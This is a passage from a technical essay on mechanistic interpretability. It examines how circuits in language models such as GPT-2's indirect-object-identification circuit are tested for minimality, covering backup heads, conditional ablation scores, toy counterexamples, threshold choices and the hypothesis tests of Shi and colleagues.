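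The layer-by-layer corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found make this account more plausible, because they occur in ordinary runs with no ablation. The corrections are also learned. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern after 5% of training, but the pattern had appeared by 21% and kept strengthening. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They measured opposing directions in the residual stream rather than effects on the answer, so it is still unknown how much of the measured self-repair these corrections explain. They cannot explain the IOI results, since GPT-2 lacks the pattern.

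Takeover by another head is the best candidate for redundancy that the model uses. Rushing and Nanda propose that many heads can perform a task such as moving a name, and that the earliest one to detect that the task is needed performs it and leaves a signal that it is done. If we ablate that head, a later head detects that the task is still needed and performs it. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis because it holds that each layer improves the current prediction instead of performing a fixed step.

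Several observations fit this explanation. On general text, the Backup Name Movers sometimes move names without any ablation, so this ability is part of the model's normal behaviour. The backups also started to move names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Some heads also respond to their own output. For example, one head in GPT-2 medium contributes less when an experimenter adds its output to its input, as one would expect if the output signals that the work is done.

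There is also evidence against this as a general account. Induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal. If a backup head simply read the first head's output, removing that output from the backup's input should be enough to activate it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tested this in Pythia-410M by removing the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads only. Backup heads that had become more active after a full ablation now showed almost no change or a slight decrease. The trigger must therefore reach them at least partly by another route, perhaps through intermediate components.

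These explanations have different implications for a minimality test. LayerNorm repair hides a head's effect without involving any other component that could belong in the circuit. Opposing neurons are active in the intact run, so an account of the normal computation should include them. A true backup may contribute little or nothing in the intact run, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the circuit is meant to explain normal behaviour or behaviour after damage.

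### An answer spread over many heads

Gao and Gao found a different arrangement in their circuit for invented labels. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety reader heads copy labels from examples of the same class as the new sentence. About two dozen others, which the researchers call brakes, push the output away from the label the model saw most recently.

Gao and Gao explain the large number of heads by a limit on how much one head can write. A head's direct contribution to the answer depends on how much attention it pays to the relevant labels and how strongly its output separates the right label from the wrong one. No head in Qwen3-4B wrote more than 0.2 nats directly. If heads alone produce a preference of 1.3 nats for the right label, at least seven must contribute, since 1.3/0.2 = 6.5. When Gao and Gao swapped the new sentence for one of the other class, 14 heads accounted for half of the resulting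 change in the answer and 46 for 80%. One reader's attention already separates the classes, though weakly, so a lack of information in single heads does not explain why so many contribute.

Ablating single heads outside the readers also had small effects. The largest was 0.14 nats, from a head that helps encode the class of the new sentence. Ablating twenty readers together caused a loss of 0.74, or 0.037 per reader on average. That average is well below the strongest reader's 0.09, so the readers' individual effects could add up to the total without any reader compensating for another. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed the score by only 0.02.

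The joint effect of the brakes in Llama-3.2-3B is harder to explain as a sum of separate effects. Gao and Gao ablated each of 288 heads separately. None changed the score by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. Yet ablating the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the score by 1.90. The separate effects could add up to 1.90 only if nearly all of the other 17 heads were brakes with effects of about 0.1 each. This suggests that the brakes partly compensate for one another, but the 95% interval for the joint effect runs from 1.12 to 2.67, and separate effects could much more easily add up to the lower end.

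Even heads with the same role were not fully interchangeable. Gao and Gao ablated seventeen of the twenty Qwen readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four. With rare words as labels, ablating the seventeen had reduced performance by 0.89 nats, and amplifying the other three only narrowed the drop to 0.46. Multiplying by eight made performance worse. They conclude that the missing readers carried information that the three lacked, but leave open why training spread the work this way.

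The spread also grows with model size. In Qwen3 base models, the largest single reader's effect falls from 22% of the intact score at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion. A fixed percentage threshold would therefore tend to miss more readers in a larger model.

Gao and Gao therefore describe groups of heads instead of a minimal set. They did not run Wang and colleagues' conditional test, which would help show how the readers' contributions combine. As other readers are removed, each remaining reader's effect should stay about the same if the contributions add, and grow if the readers compensate for one another.

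## Necessity after other components are removed

When several heads can do the same job, each may matter only once the others are gone. Wang and colleagues therefore let the experimenter remove some other components before testing the one in question. A circuit C meets their minimality criterion if, for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

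is large. They call this difference the minimality score of v. Everything outside C stays ablated throughout, so the score describes the circuit running alone. K may be empty, in which case the score is the size of the single-removal effect inside the circuit.

### Why the criterion keeps both copies

The model with two copies of the same machinery, C₁ and C₂, has a score F of 3 if at least one copy works and 0 if neither does. In this example, each copy is a chain that fails when any link is missing. Removing any single component breaks one copy, but the other keeps F at 3, so the single-removal test gives 0 for every component.

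Every component of the circuit made of both copies passes this criterion, so the circuit keeps both. For any component v of C₁, let K = C₂. Removing K leaves only C₁, and F is 3. Removing v as well breaks the chain and lowers F to 0, so v scores 3. Choosing K = C₁ gives the same result for any component of C₂. If the circuit also included a component that neither copy uses, that component would score 0 for every K, and the circuit would fail.

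The circuit C₁ on its own also passes with K empty, since removing any link takes F from 3 to 0. So the criterion does not favour the circuit with both copies over the circuit with one. Completeness requires the second copy, because removing C₁ breaks the one-copy circuit but not the full model, and this version of minimality allows the second copy to stay.

### Scores for the twenty-six heads

For each head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues list the set K and the two values of F. The table below adds the signed change and its size as a share of the full model's 3.56.

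| Head v | Class | Removed first (K) | F without K | F without K and v | Change | Share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 | 10% |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | −0.35 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 | 6% |
| 10.10 | Backup | the three Name Movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | −0.23 | 6% |
| 10.6 | Backup | all heads above | 1.88 | 1.65 | −0.23 | 6% |
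| 10.2 | Backup | all heads above | 1.65 | 1.49 | −0.16 | 4% |
| 10.1 | Backup | all heads above | 1.49 | 1.37 | −0.12 | 3% |
| 11.2 | Backup | all heads above | 1.37 | 0.95 | −0.42 | 12% |
| 9.7 | Backup | all heads above | 0.95 | 0.81 | −0.14 | 4% |
| 11.9 | Backup | other Name Movers, Negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 1.1% |
| 9.0 | Backup | other Name Movers, Negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 1.1% |
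| 10.7 | Negative | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 | 26% |
| 11.10 | Negative | 10.7 | 3.27 | 4.07 | +0.80 | 22% |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | rest of class | 1.01 | 0.24 | −0.77 | 22% |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | rest of class | 0.92 | 0.24 | −0.68 | 19% |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | rest of class | 0.86 | 0.24 | −0.62 | 17% |
| 7.3 | S-Inhibition | rest of class | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 5% |
| 5.5 | Induction | rest of class | 2.12 | 0.97 | −1.15 | 32% |
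| 6.9 | Induction | rest of class | 1.46 | 0.97 | −0.49 | 14% |
| 5.9 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | −0.74 | 21% |
| 5.8 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | −0.24 | 7% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | rest of class | 1.90 | 0.60 | −1.30 | 37% |
| 0.10 | Duplicate Token | rest of class | 1.66 | 0.60 | −1.06 | 30% |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | rest of class | 1.05 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 13% |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 2.2 | 2.28 | 1.31 | −0.97 | 27% |
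| 2.2 | Previous Token | 4.11 | 1.75 | 1.31 | −0.44 | 12% |

The row for head 0.1 starts with a circuit that has already lost the other two Duplicate Token heads, 0.10 and 3.0, and scores 1.90. Removing 0.1 as well lowers the score to 0.60, a loss of 1.30, or 37% of the model's score. Backup heads 11.9 and 9.0 have much smaller effects, each changing F by 0.04, from 0.45 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues treat a change of 1% of the model's score as enough, but whether a change that small should count depends on the threshold one chooses.

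From the second row to the ninth, each starts from the score at which the previous one ended, because its K contains the heads that the researchers had already removed. A head's score depends on its place in the order they chose. They removed 9.9 from the complete circuit, but they had already removed eight other heads when they tested 9.7.

The minimality score is the absolute value of the change in F, so it doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts. Removing head 9.6, one of the three main Name Movers, raised F from 1.91 to 2.11 when 9.9 and 10.0 had already been removed, although one would expect its removal to lower F. The backup heads may respond more strongly, or the Negative heads may oppose less, once the last Name Mover is gone, but the table doesn't provide enough evidence to tell. Head 9.6 still passes with a score of 0.20, the same as if its removal had lowered F by 0.20. Its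 removal might well lower F with a different K.

A high score also doesn't indicate what a head does. Head 11.2 attends mostly to the wrong name, yet it has the highest score of the eight backups: removing it lowers F by 0.42. Head 9.0, which behaves much like an ordinary Name Mover, is tied for the lowest score.

### Two values for the same circuit

The row for 9.9 has an empty K, so its starting value of 2.62 should be F(C), the score of the whole circuit. But Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model, which implies that F(C) is 3.10. They do not explain the difference in the appendix that contains the table.

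The two numbers may belong to slightly different circuits. Wang and colleagues count 28 heads in the abstract of the ICLR 2023 version, but 26 in the preprint that contains the table. The numbers may also come from different ablation settings, since *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* warns about such settings based partly on the IOI circuit. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

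The choice of F(C) matters most for head 9.9. If the circuit scores 3.10, removing this head lowers its score by 0.84, which is 24% of the model's score instead of 10%. The other rows compare two circuits with components removed, using scores from the same table, so they do not depend on F(C).

Starting from an F of 2.62, the table also gives the effects of removing a few heads on their own. In the row for 4.11, F starts at 2.28 with only 2.2 missing, so removing 2.2 alone lowers F by 0.34. Removing 2.2 after 4.11 lowers it by 0.44. The conditional test therefore changes little for 2.2, which would have passed without it. The same calculation works for 4.11 and the two Negative heads. The table gives no single-removal effect for the remaining 21 heads, so readers cannot tell how many of them pass only because of the K that the researchers chose.

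Comparing a whole class with its individual heads gives more information about redundancy. Restoring one Duplicate Token head to a circuit that has lost all three adds 1.30, 1.06 or 0.45, depending on the head. These gains sum to 2.81, but restoring all three heads adds only 2.02 (from 0.60 to 2.62). The heads partly substitute for each other, and this holds even if F(C) is 3.10 rather than 2.62. The individual gains for the four S-Inhibition heads sum to 2.26, and restoring all four adds 2.38. This looks much more like additive contributions, though the comparison depends on F(C) being 2.62. Both classes pass the criterion, which does not distinguish partial substitution from additive contributions.

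### Relevance in some circumstance

A component passes if removing it changes F in at least one version of the circuit that already has other components removed. This shows that the component can affect F, which is much weaker than showing that the behaviour depends on it.

Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causes, in *Causes and Explanations* (2013), also repairs the but-for test with a contingency, in which certain other variables take different values. They choose the contingency for the particular cause and effect, much as Wang and colleagues choose K for each head. Several versions of the definition have followed, as *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) notes, and they differ mainly in which contingencies they allow.

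The second part of *Causes and Explanations* gives a version with a safeguard that Wang's criterion lacks. The contingency must leave the effect in place as long as the candidate cause keeps its actual value. In the toy model with heads A, H1 and H2, suppose H1 and H2 both write the mark in the intact run. The contingency for testing H2 is the removal of H1. F stays at 4 while H2 still writes 1, so this contingency meets the safeguard. Removing H2 as well takes F to 0, so H2 is a cause.

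Now suppose H2 is a backup that writes 0 while H1 works. Removing H1 and holding H2 at its actual value of 0 takes F to 0, so the safeguard rules out the contingency, and H2's output of 0 is not a cause of the right answer. Wang's criterion gives H2 a score of 4 in both cases, because it allows H2 to become active once H1 is removed and does not depend on what H2 wrote before. Passing the criterion therefore does not show what produced the answer in the intact run.

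The NESS test from legal theory, which Dyrkolbotn discusses, has a similar requirement for the other conditions. It defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. H1 passes because A and H1 together are sufficient and A alone is not. For circuits, the test would require that C without K still does the task and that removing v as well stops it from doing so. Wang's K sets often fail the first requirement. In half of the 26 rows, removing K alone changes F by more than 1 from its starting value of 2.62. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, F falls to 0.45, so the minimality test compares two circuits that both barely work.

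### Choosing K

For each head in a 26-head circuit, the set K can be any of about 33.6 million subsets of the other 25 heads. Wang and colleagues chose K by hand. For most heads they used the rest of the head's class, and where this gave a low score they looked for a set that gave a higher one. For the Induction heads 5.8 and 5.9, for example, K consists of the two Negative heads.

A hand-picked K can show that a component passes, because the criterion only requires that some K exist. Showing that a component fails is much harder, because it requires that no K works. If a researcher tries twenty sets without finding a large effect, the component may be irrelevant or the researcher may have missed the right set. In the 67-head circuit that Gao and Gao describe, each head would have about 70 billion billion possible K sets.

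Searching over more sets K also makes the test easier to pass. Measurements of F are noisy because they use a finite sample of sentences, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to exceed the true difference. With enough sets, a component with no effect can pass a 1% threshold. Remeasuring the difference for the selected K on new sentences would remove this bias.

Wang and colleagues already had a way to find K without picking it by hand, a greedy search they used to look for completeness gaps. At each step, the search sampled ten heads from the circuit and added to K the one that changed F the most. That change is the same quantity as the minimality score, but they did not report using the search to look for a K for each head.

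### A pair of components that cancel

Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin examined Wang's three criteria in a post written during the winter 2023–24 ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. They built small models for which they could score every possible circuit, and assumed zero ablation for simplicity.

One of their models performs a task with two halves. Node A does one half, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other, but B₁ normally suppresses B₂, which serves as a backup. F is 1 if both halves succeed and 0.5 if only one does.

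| Circuit | F | Meets the minimality criterion | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B₁, B₂ (the full model) | 1 | yes | yes |
| A, B₁ | 1 | yes | no |
| A, B₂ | 1 | yes | no |
| B₁, B₂ | 0.5 | yes | no |
| A | 0.5 | yes | no |

In the full model, B₁ passes with K = {B₂} and B₂ passes with K = {B₁}. But every other circuit in the table passes too, including those that do only half the task. The criterion doesn't compare a circuit with the model, so it can't identify one that matches. Only completeness separates the full set from the two faithful pairs, because it requires the backup. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin regard this requirement as a design decision with arguments on both sides.

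Their more damaging example contains no redundancy. Node A performs the task perfectly, a second node always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The final output is the sum of all three. The second and third nodes cancel when both are present, but if only one of them is present, the output is wrong and F is 0.

| Circuit | F | Meets the minimality criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 | yes | removing any one node takes F to 0 |
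| A, −1 | 0 | yes | removing −1 raises F to 1, and A matters once −1 is gone |
| A, +1 | 0 | yes | the same, with +1 in place of −1 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | no | F is 0 whatever one removes |
| A | 1 | yes | removing A takes F to 0 |

All three nodes of the full model pass the minimality test, even though deleting −1 and +1 together would not reduce performance. Both A alone and the full model are faithful, complete and minimal by Wang's definitions. If −1 and +1 did not quite cancel, A alone would be more faithful than the full model.

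This failure comes from testing components one at a time when the two can only be removed together. The "some K" clause does not cause it, because each node passes with K empty, so a strict single-removal test would also keep the useless pair. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin conclude that one should compute the score for every subset of components, which is a stronger definition but requires far more computation.

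The circuit of A and −1 raises a separate problem. It fails the task completely, but −1 passes the test because removing it would make the circuit work. Head 9.6 is a less extreme case of the same problem. Requiring that F fall when v is removed would reject −1, but judging by the table, it would also reject Wang's Negative heads, which the intact model uses. A better fix is to check whether removing v moves the circuit's score further from the intact model's.

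### Does the example carry over to real circuits?

Whether the pair passes the test depends on the type of ablation, because its outputs are constant. Under mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, a node that always outputs −1 has an average of −1, so ablating it changes nothing. Both extra nodes would then score 0 for every K and fail, as they should. Replacing their outputs with those from another sentence would have the same result.

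Two components can still each have a nonzero minimality score when removing both leaves F unchanged. Suppose A adds 3 to the logit difference on IOI sentences, P adds 2 and N subtracts 2, and all three write 0 on average over the reference sentences that supply the ablation values. Under mean ablation, F is 3 for the full circuit, 1 without P, 5 without N, and 3 without both. P and N therefore each have a minimality score of 2.

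P and N resemble the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, which push the same logit in opposite directions. The whole circuit also behaves a little like this example. All 26 heads pass the minimality test, but the naïve 13-head circuit, which leaves out half of them, comes closer to the model's score than the full circuit does.

The parallel is incomplete, because A alone is as complete as the full model in the toy example, whereas the 13-head circuit did worse than the 26-head one when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. Under the more demanding greedy search, however, the two circuits showed similarly large gaps.

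### Splitting and merging components

Uit de Bos and Arcuschin also merged −1 and +1 into a single node, O, which always outputs 0, without changing what the network computes. Removing O never changes F, whatever other components are removed, so O fails the test and the circuit of A and O is not minimal. If O is split back into −1 and +1, the circuit passes.

Some dependence on the level of detail is natural. If a researcher splits an attention head into a separate node for each position in the sentence, some of those nodes may do nothing, and the researcher should be able to discard them. In the O example, the finer graph instead makes the useless part harder to discard, because the criterion now tests its two halves separately, and each half does damage that the other offsets.

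They give another example to show that splitting can also make a passing circuit fail. A new node, Σ, adds −1 and +1 and passes the sum to the output. Removing Σ from the full circuit removes a contribution of 0, so they conclude that Σ has no high minimality score. But this holds only when K is empty. If K contains the −1 node, Σ passes on only +1, the output is wrong and F is 0. Removing Σ then removes the error and returns F to 1, so Σ scores 1 and passes. The finer circuit is therefore still minimal by Wang's definition, and the example shows again how easily a useless component can pass when the definition requires a high score for only some K.

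The issue matters in practice because circuits have no natural level of detail. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but the circuit is only 1.1% of the model when nodes are counted as they defined them, as heads at particular positions in the sentence. A single head's output could also be split by content. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where it first occurred. Scrambling the name signal from all four heads lowered F from 3.55 to 2.45, and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Both signals would therefore pass the test as separate components, at least for the group as a whole. Testing whole heads cannot show whether each head carries both signals.

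Researchers who claim that a circuit is minimal therefore need to specify the graph in which the claim holds. If they test each head as a separate node, the circuit may pass and still contain a useless pair of heads, which they would find only by testing the two heads as one component.

### What a pass is worth

Wang and colleagues say their results ensure that they "did not interpret irrelevant nodes". If we ignore the size of the drop, the criterion supports a limited version of that claim. A head fails the test if removing it never changes F, no matter which set K of other components is removed first. A head that passes therefore has some effect under the chosen ablation. This is useful after a search that may have included irrelevant heads. Unlike the single-removal test, the criterion does not reject H1 and H2 just because each can cover for the other.

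Passing the test does not show that the head helps, that it was active in the intact run, or that the circuit contains no smaller one that does as well. Much of the information is in K, the set of components removed beforehand, which a list of scores leaves out. For example, removing head 9.9 lowers F by 0.36 when the rest of the circuit is present, while removing head 9.0 lowers F by 0.04 after the other Name Movers and the Negative heads have been removed. These are different findings, but both count as passes. Reporting K and the sign of the change alongside each score lets readers tell them apart.

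## How large a drop counts as meaningful

Removing almost any component changes the score a little, so every minimality test needs a rule for which changes count. Wang and colleagues count any change of at least 1% of the full model's score. Two Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit, heads 9.0 and 11.9, pass with a change of 0.04. With a 5% threshold, those two and three more Backup heads would have failed, and the 26-head circuit would not have counted as minimal.

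Researchers have counted a drop as meaningful when it reaches a fixed size, when the circuit is no longer faithful without the component, or when removing the component changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one would. These criteria test different things, so the same component can meet one and fail another.

### A fixed amount

Wang and colleagues report that every head in the circuit scored at least 1% of F(M) = 3.56, or about 0.036, but they don't justify the choice of 1%. A percentage threshold is easy to apply, and a reader who prefers 3% or 10% can apply that to the published scores instead. However, it ignores how much an irrelevant component would change the score in the same experiment.

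The size of a meaningful drop depends partly on the number of sentences tested. Suppose that ablating an irrelevant head shifts the logit difference by a random amount on each sentence, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Over 100 sentences, the measured average has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, which is larger than the 0.036 floor. The average shift would then exceed the floor in one direction or the other about 48% of the time. Over 10,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.005, and the average shift would almost never exceed the floor. A 1% floor therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the sample size and the spread across sentences.

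Whether a component passes the floor also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If 50 heads contributed equally to a score of 3.56, each would contribute 0.071 and pass. If 200 edges contributed equally to the same score, each would contribute 0.018 and fail, although the network would be doing the same thing.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a way to fine-tune a model so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges. The resulting circuits, for four tasks in eight models, have between 3 and 1,976 edges. Senthil Kumar switched off each circuit's edges one at a time, using a sample of 120 edges for some circuits, and counted an edge as individually necessary if accuracy fell by at least 0.05. Among circuits with at most 8 edges, the median share of individually necessary edges was 100%. In the largest circuit for completing Python docstrings, no edge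 was individually necessary. The median share for each task was between 2.5% and 15%, and 0% for comparable circuits from models without the fine-tuning.

Edges that each fall short of the threshold can still matter together, as the paper acknowledges. When Senthil Kumar removed whole circuits from the model, median accuracy on the docstring task fell from 1.00 to 0.00, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.97.

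### Crossing the tolerance

A circuit counts as faithful if its score is within some tolerance of the full model's. A natural definition is then that a component is needed if removing it from the circuit moves the score outside that range. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls such a component a "breaking point", and a circuit is locally minimal if every component is a breaking point.

*Explaining the Explainer*, a study of formula-fitting transformers, counts a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is within 0.1 of the full model's, and as minimal if removing any one component leaves its accuracy at least 0.1 away. Both distances are measured from the full model, so the closer a circuit already is to the 0.1 limit, the smaller the drop that removing a component has to cause.

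Here are two invented circuits for a model that scores 3.56, with a tolerance of 0.50.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit's score | 3.10 | 3.46 |
| Gap to the model | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Loss when the component goes | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Gap afterwards | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Verdict | needed | not needed |

A component counts as needed only if it contributes more than the tolerance minus the existing gap. This threshold is 0.04 in circuit A and 0.40 in circuit B, so the component in A counts as needed and the one in B does not, even though the one in B contributes six times as much.

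This result is sensible for deciding which parts one could delete and still have an acceptable circuit, but misleading as a measure of how much each part contributes. Each verdict also applies only to deleting that component alone. If circuit B has two components worth 0.30 each, and their effects add, deleting either is fine, but deleting both leaves a gap of 0.70.

The choice of tolerance can determine the outcome. If a circuit has a gap of 0.46 and the tolerance is also set at 0.46, every component whose removal lowers the score at all becomes a breaking point. *Explaining the Explainer* chose 0.1 empirically, to balance flexibility against specificity. That is a reasonable start, but a reader would want to know how the verdicts change at 0.05 or 0.2.

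An absolute gap between the circuit's accuracy and the model's only makes sense as a minimality test if the circuit was within the tolerance to begin with. A circuit that does much better than the model is not. The same researchers found a 50-component circuit for predicting the logarithm operator that ranks the right operator first in 66% of cases, while the full model does so in 31%. Their definition uses the absolute gap, which is already 0.35 here, so a component whose removal changed nothing would still meet the 0.1 requirement on this measure. They also require the gap for the top two and top three predictions, and the top-three requirement may still rule out such a component.

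Senthil Kumar uses 0.05 both as the tolerance for the whole circuit, relative to the full model or its fine-tuned version, and as the drop, relative to the circuit, that makes a single edge count as necessary. Suppose a circuit scores 0.04 below the full model, and removing one of its edges lowers the score by another 0.02. The circuit is then 0.06 below the full model and no longer faithful, so the edge is a breaking point, but a drop of 0.02 is too small for it to count as individually necessary.

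### Comparison with irrelevant edges

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test whether removing an edge changes the circuit's output more than removing an edge that does not matter, instead of comparing the change to a fixed number. They present this as a principled way to set the kind of threshold that Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm leaves to the user.

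They start with the change from removing an edge e from a circuit C:

δ(e, C) = average over sentences of |score of C − score of C without e|.

The absolute value is inside the average, whereas Wang and colleagues average first and then take the absolute value. In this invented example, two edges affect four sentences.

| Edge | Change on each sentence | Mean absolute change (Shi) | Absolute mean change (Wang) |
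|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Edge a might favour whichever name comes first in the sentence, which helps when that name is the right answer and hurts when it isn't. Shi's measure ranks it above edge b, while Wang's gives it no importance. Shi's measure is better if the circuit should match the model on each sentence, and Wang's is better if only average performance matters.

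Random shifts no longer cancel when the researcher uses the mean absolute change. If the shifts of the irrelevant head described earlier follow a bell curve, its mean absolute change is about 0.40, or 11% of the model's score, however many sentences the researcher uses. Almost every component would pass a 1% floor on this measure. Comparing with irrelevant edges solves this problem because they produce the same sort of random shifts.

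### Inflated circuits

The comparison requires edges known to be irrelevant. Edges inside the circuit can't be used, because the test is meant to determine whether they are irrelevant. Edges outside the circuit are already ablated, so removing one changes nothing.

Shi and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of removing an irrelevant edge. They draw a random path from the model's input to its output that contains at least one edge outside the circuit, and add it to the circuit to get an inflated circuit. They then remove one of the new edges at random and measure δ in the inflated circuit. For example, the path might run from the input to the MLP in layer 3, then to head 7.1, then to the output. If they remove the edge from the MLP to head 7.1 and the score changes by 0.004 on average, then 0.004 is one sample of the effect.

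The comparison assumes that a random path is irrelevant. This is plausible in a large graph where few edges matter for any one task, but less safe if the circuit leaves out something important. Adding a random path may then restore part of what is missing, and removing it again will cause a real change. This would make the comparison edges look more important than they should, and genuine circuit edges would be harder to distinguish from them.

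### From comparisons to a verdict

The null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the data contradict it, is that the circuit edge e\* beats a randomly added edge more than 90% of the time:

P(δ(e\*, circuit) > δ(random edge, inflated circuit)) > q\*, with q\* = 0.9.

Shi and colleagues test the hypothesis that an edge e\* has a larger effect than irrelevant edges at least 90% of the time, and call the edge unnecessary if the data are strong evidence against it. They draw many random edges and count how often e\* has the larger effect. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The p-value is the probability, at that rate, of a count this low or lower. A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is below 90%.

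A whole circuit fails if the test rejects even one of its edges, and testing many edges at the usual 5% level would produce false alarms. With 50 independent tests of edges exactly at the 90% boundary, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the test rejects any of the 50 edges only if its p-value is below 0.001.

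With 10,000 draws, an edge at the 90% boundary wins 9,000 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 30. At the corrected level of 0.001, the test rejects an edge that wins about 8,905 or fewer. An edge with 8,940 wins therefore passes, though it would fail at the uncorrected 5% level. An edge no better than a typical irrelevant one wins about 5,000, which is 133 standard deviations below the boundary average, so the test always rejects it.

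With only 10 draws, the expected number of wins is 9, and the same 50 edges produce very different verdicts.

| Wins out of 10 | p-value | Rejected at 0.05 | Rejected at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.070 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.013 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.0016 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.00015 | yes | yes |

An edge that beats only 5 of 10 irrelevant edges now passes, so a typical irrelevant edge, which wins half its comparisons, would pass about 62% of the time. With two draws, no edge could fail, because even losing both comparisons has a probability of 0.01 under the null hypothesis, which is too high to reject it.

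### Passing by default

In most scientific tests, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, such as a drug not working. In this test, the null hypothesis is that the edge is needed. A circuit passes unless there is enough evidence that an edge is unnecessary, so anything that weakens the test favours the circuit. Using too few draws weakens it, as does the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence against each edge when a circuit has more edges to test.

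Shi and colleagues have two other tests that a circuit passes if the null hypothesis is not rejected. One checks whether the circuit and the model perform equally well, and the other whether anything relevant is left after removing the circuit. They say they did not study how often these two tests miss a real failure. The minimality test works the same way, although their 1,000 or 10,000 draws per test make it far more sensitive than the ten-draw version.

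Extra draws only help with one source of error. The test uses a single number for the effect of e\*, which the researchers estimate from a fixed set of examples. For one of the circuits, that set has 40 sequences of 300 tokens. If the estimate is too high by chance, it is too high in all 10,000 comparisons, and the p-value does not reflect this error. Repeating the test on a new set of examples would reveal it.

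Some unnecessary edges also pass at the 90% level, because a tenth of irrelevant edges have effects in the top tenth by definition. If an unnecessary edge in the circuit behaves like a random draw from the irrelevant edges, it has roughly a 10% chance of passing, and so does a circuit with one such edge. A circuit with several would almost certainly fail.

An unimportant edge can also have a larger effect than irrelevant edges, because irrelevant edges may barely change the score. The next table applies all three rules to invented edges in circuit B, which scores 3.46 against the model's 3.56. Removing a given edge lowers the score by the same amount on every sentence, so Shi's and Wang's measures agree.

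| Loss from removing the edge | 90% of irrelevant edges change the score by less than | Fixed 1% floor (0.036) | Tolerance of 0.50 | Comparison with irrelevant edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | not needed | not needed | needed |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | needed | not needed | not needed |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | needed | needed | needed |

The edge whose deletion lowers the score by 0.01 probably contributes to the behaviour, because irrelevant edges rarely have an effect that large. But the drop is only 0.3% of the model's score. Whether to keep the edge depends on whether the researcher wants a complete list of what has an effect or a short explanation of the behaviour. The test result isn't enough to decide this, so it helps to report the size of the effect as well.

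### Six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the test to six circuits from the literature. Two come from Tracr, a program that compiles hand-written code into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks.

| Circuit | Network | Task | Random edges drawn | Minimality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Compiled transformer | Reverse a short sequence | 1,000 | passes |
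| Tracr, proportion | Compiled transformer | Compute the share of tokens that are "x" | 1,000 | passes |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | Continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text | 1,000 | passes |
| Docstring | 4 layers, attention only | Give the next variable name in a Python docstring | 1,000 | unclear |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Name the indirect object | 10,000 | fails |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one | 10,000 | fails |

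The two compiled circuits serve as a control, showing that the test does not reject circuits that are correct by construction. They don't show whether the test catches superfluous edges, but one could check this by adding useless edges to the same circuits and testing them again.

The two circuits that fail are from GPT-2 small, the only network in the group that people have used as a general language model. Their tests used ten times as many draws as the others, but that doesn't explain the failures. With 50 edges, the cut-off is about 89% of comparisons for 10,000 draws and about 87% for 1,000, so the extra draws would change the result only for an edge in the narrow range between the two.

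The paper contradicts itself about whether the Docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text and its results table count the circuit as passing, but the appendix on minimality lists only the Induction and Tracr circuits as passing. The appendix adds that fewer than half of the Docstring edges differ significantly from the irrelevant ones. The written results do not show which account is wrong, so the circuit is not a reliable example of either outcome until someone reruns the test.

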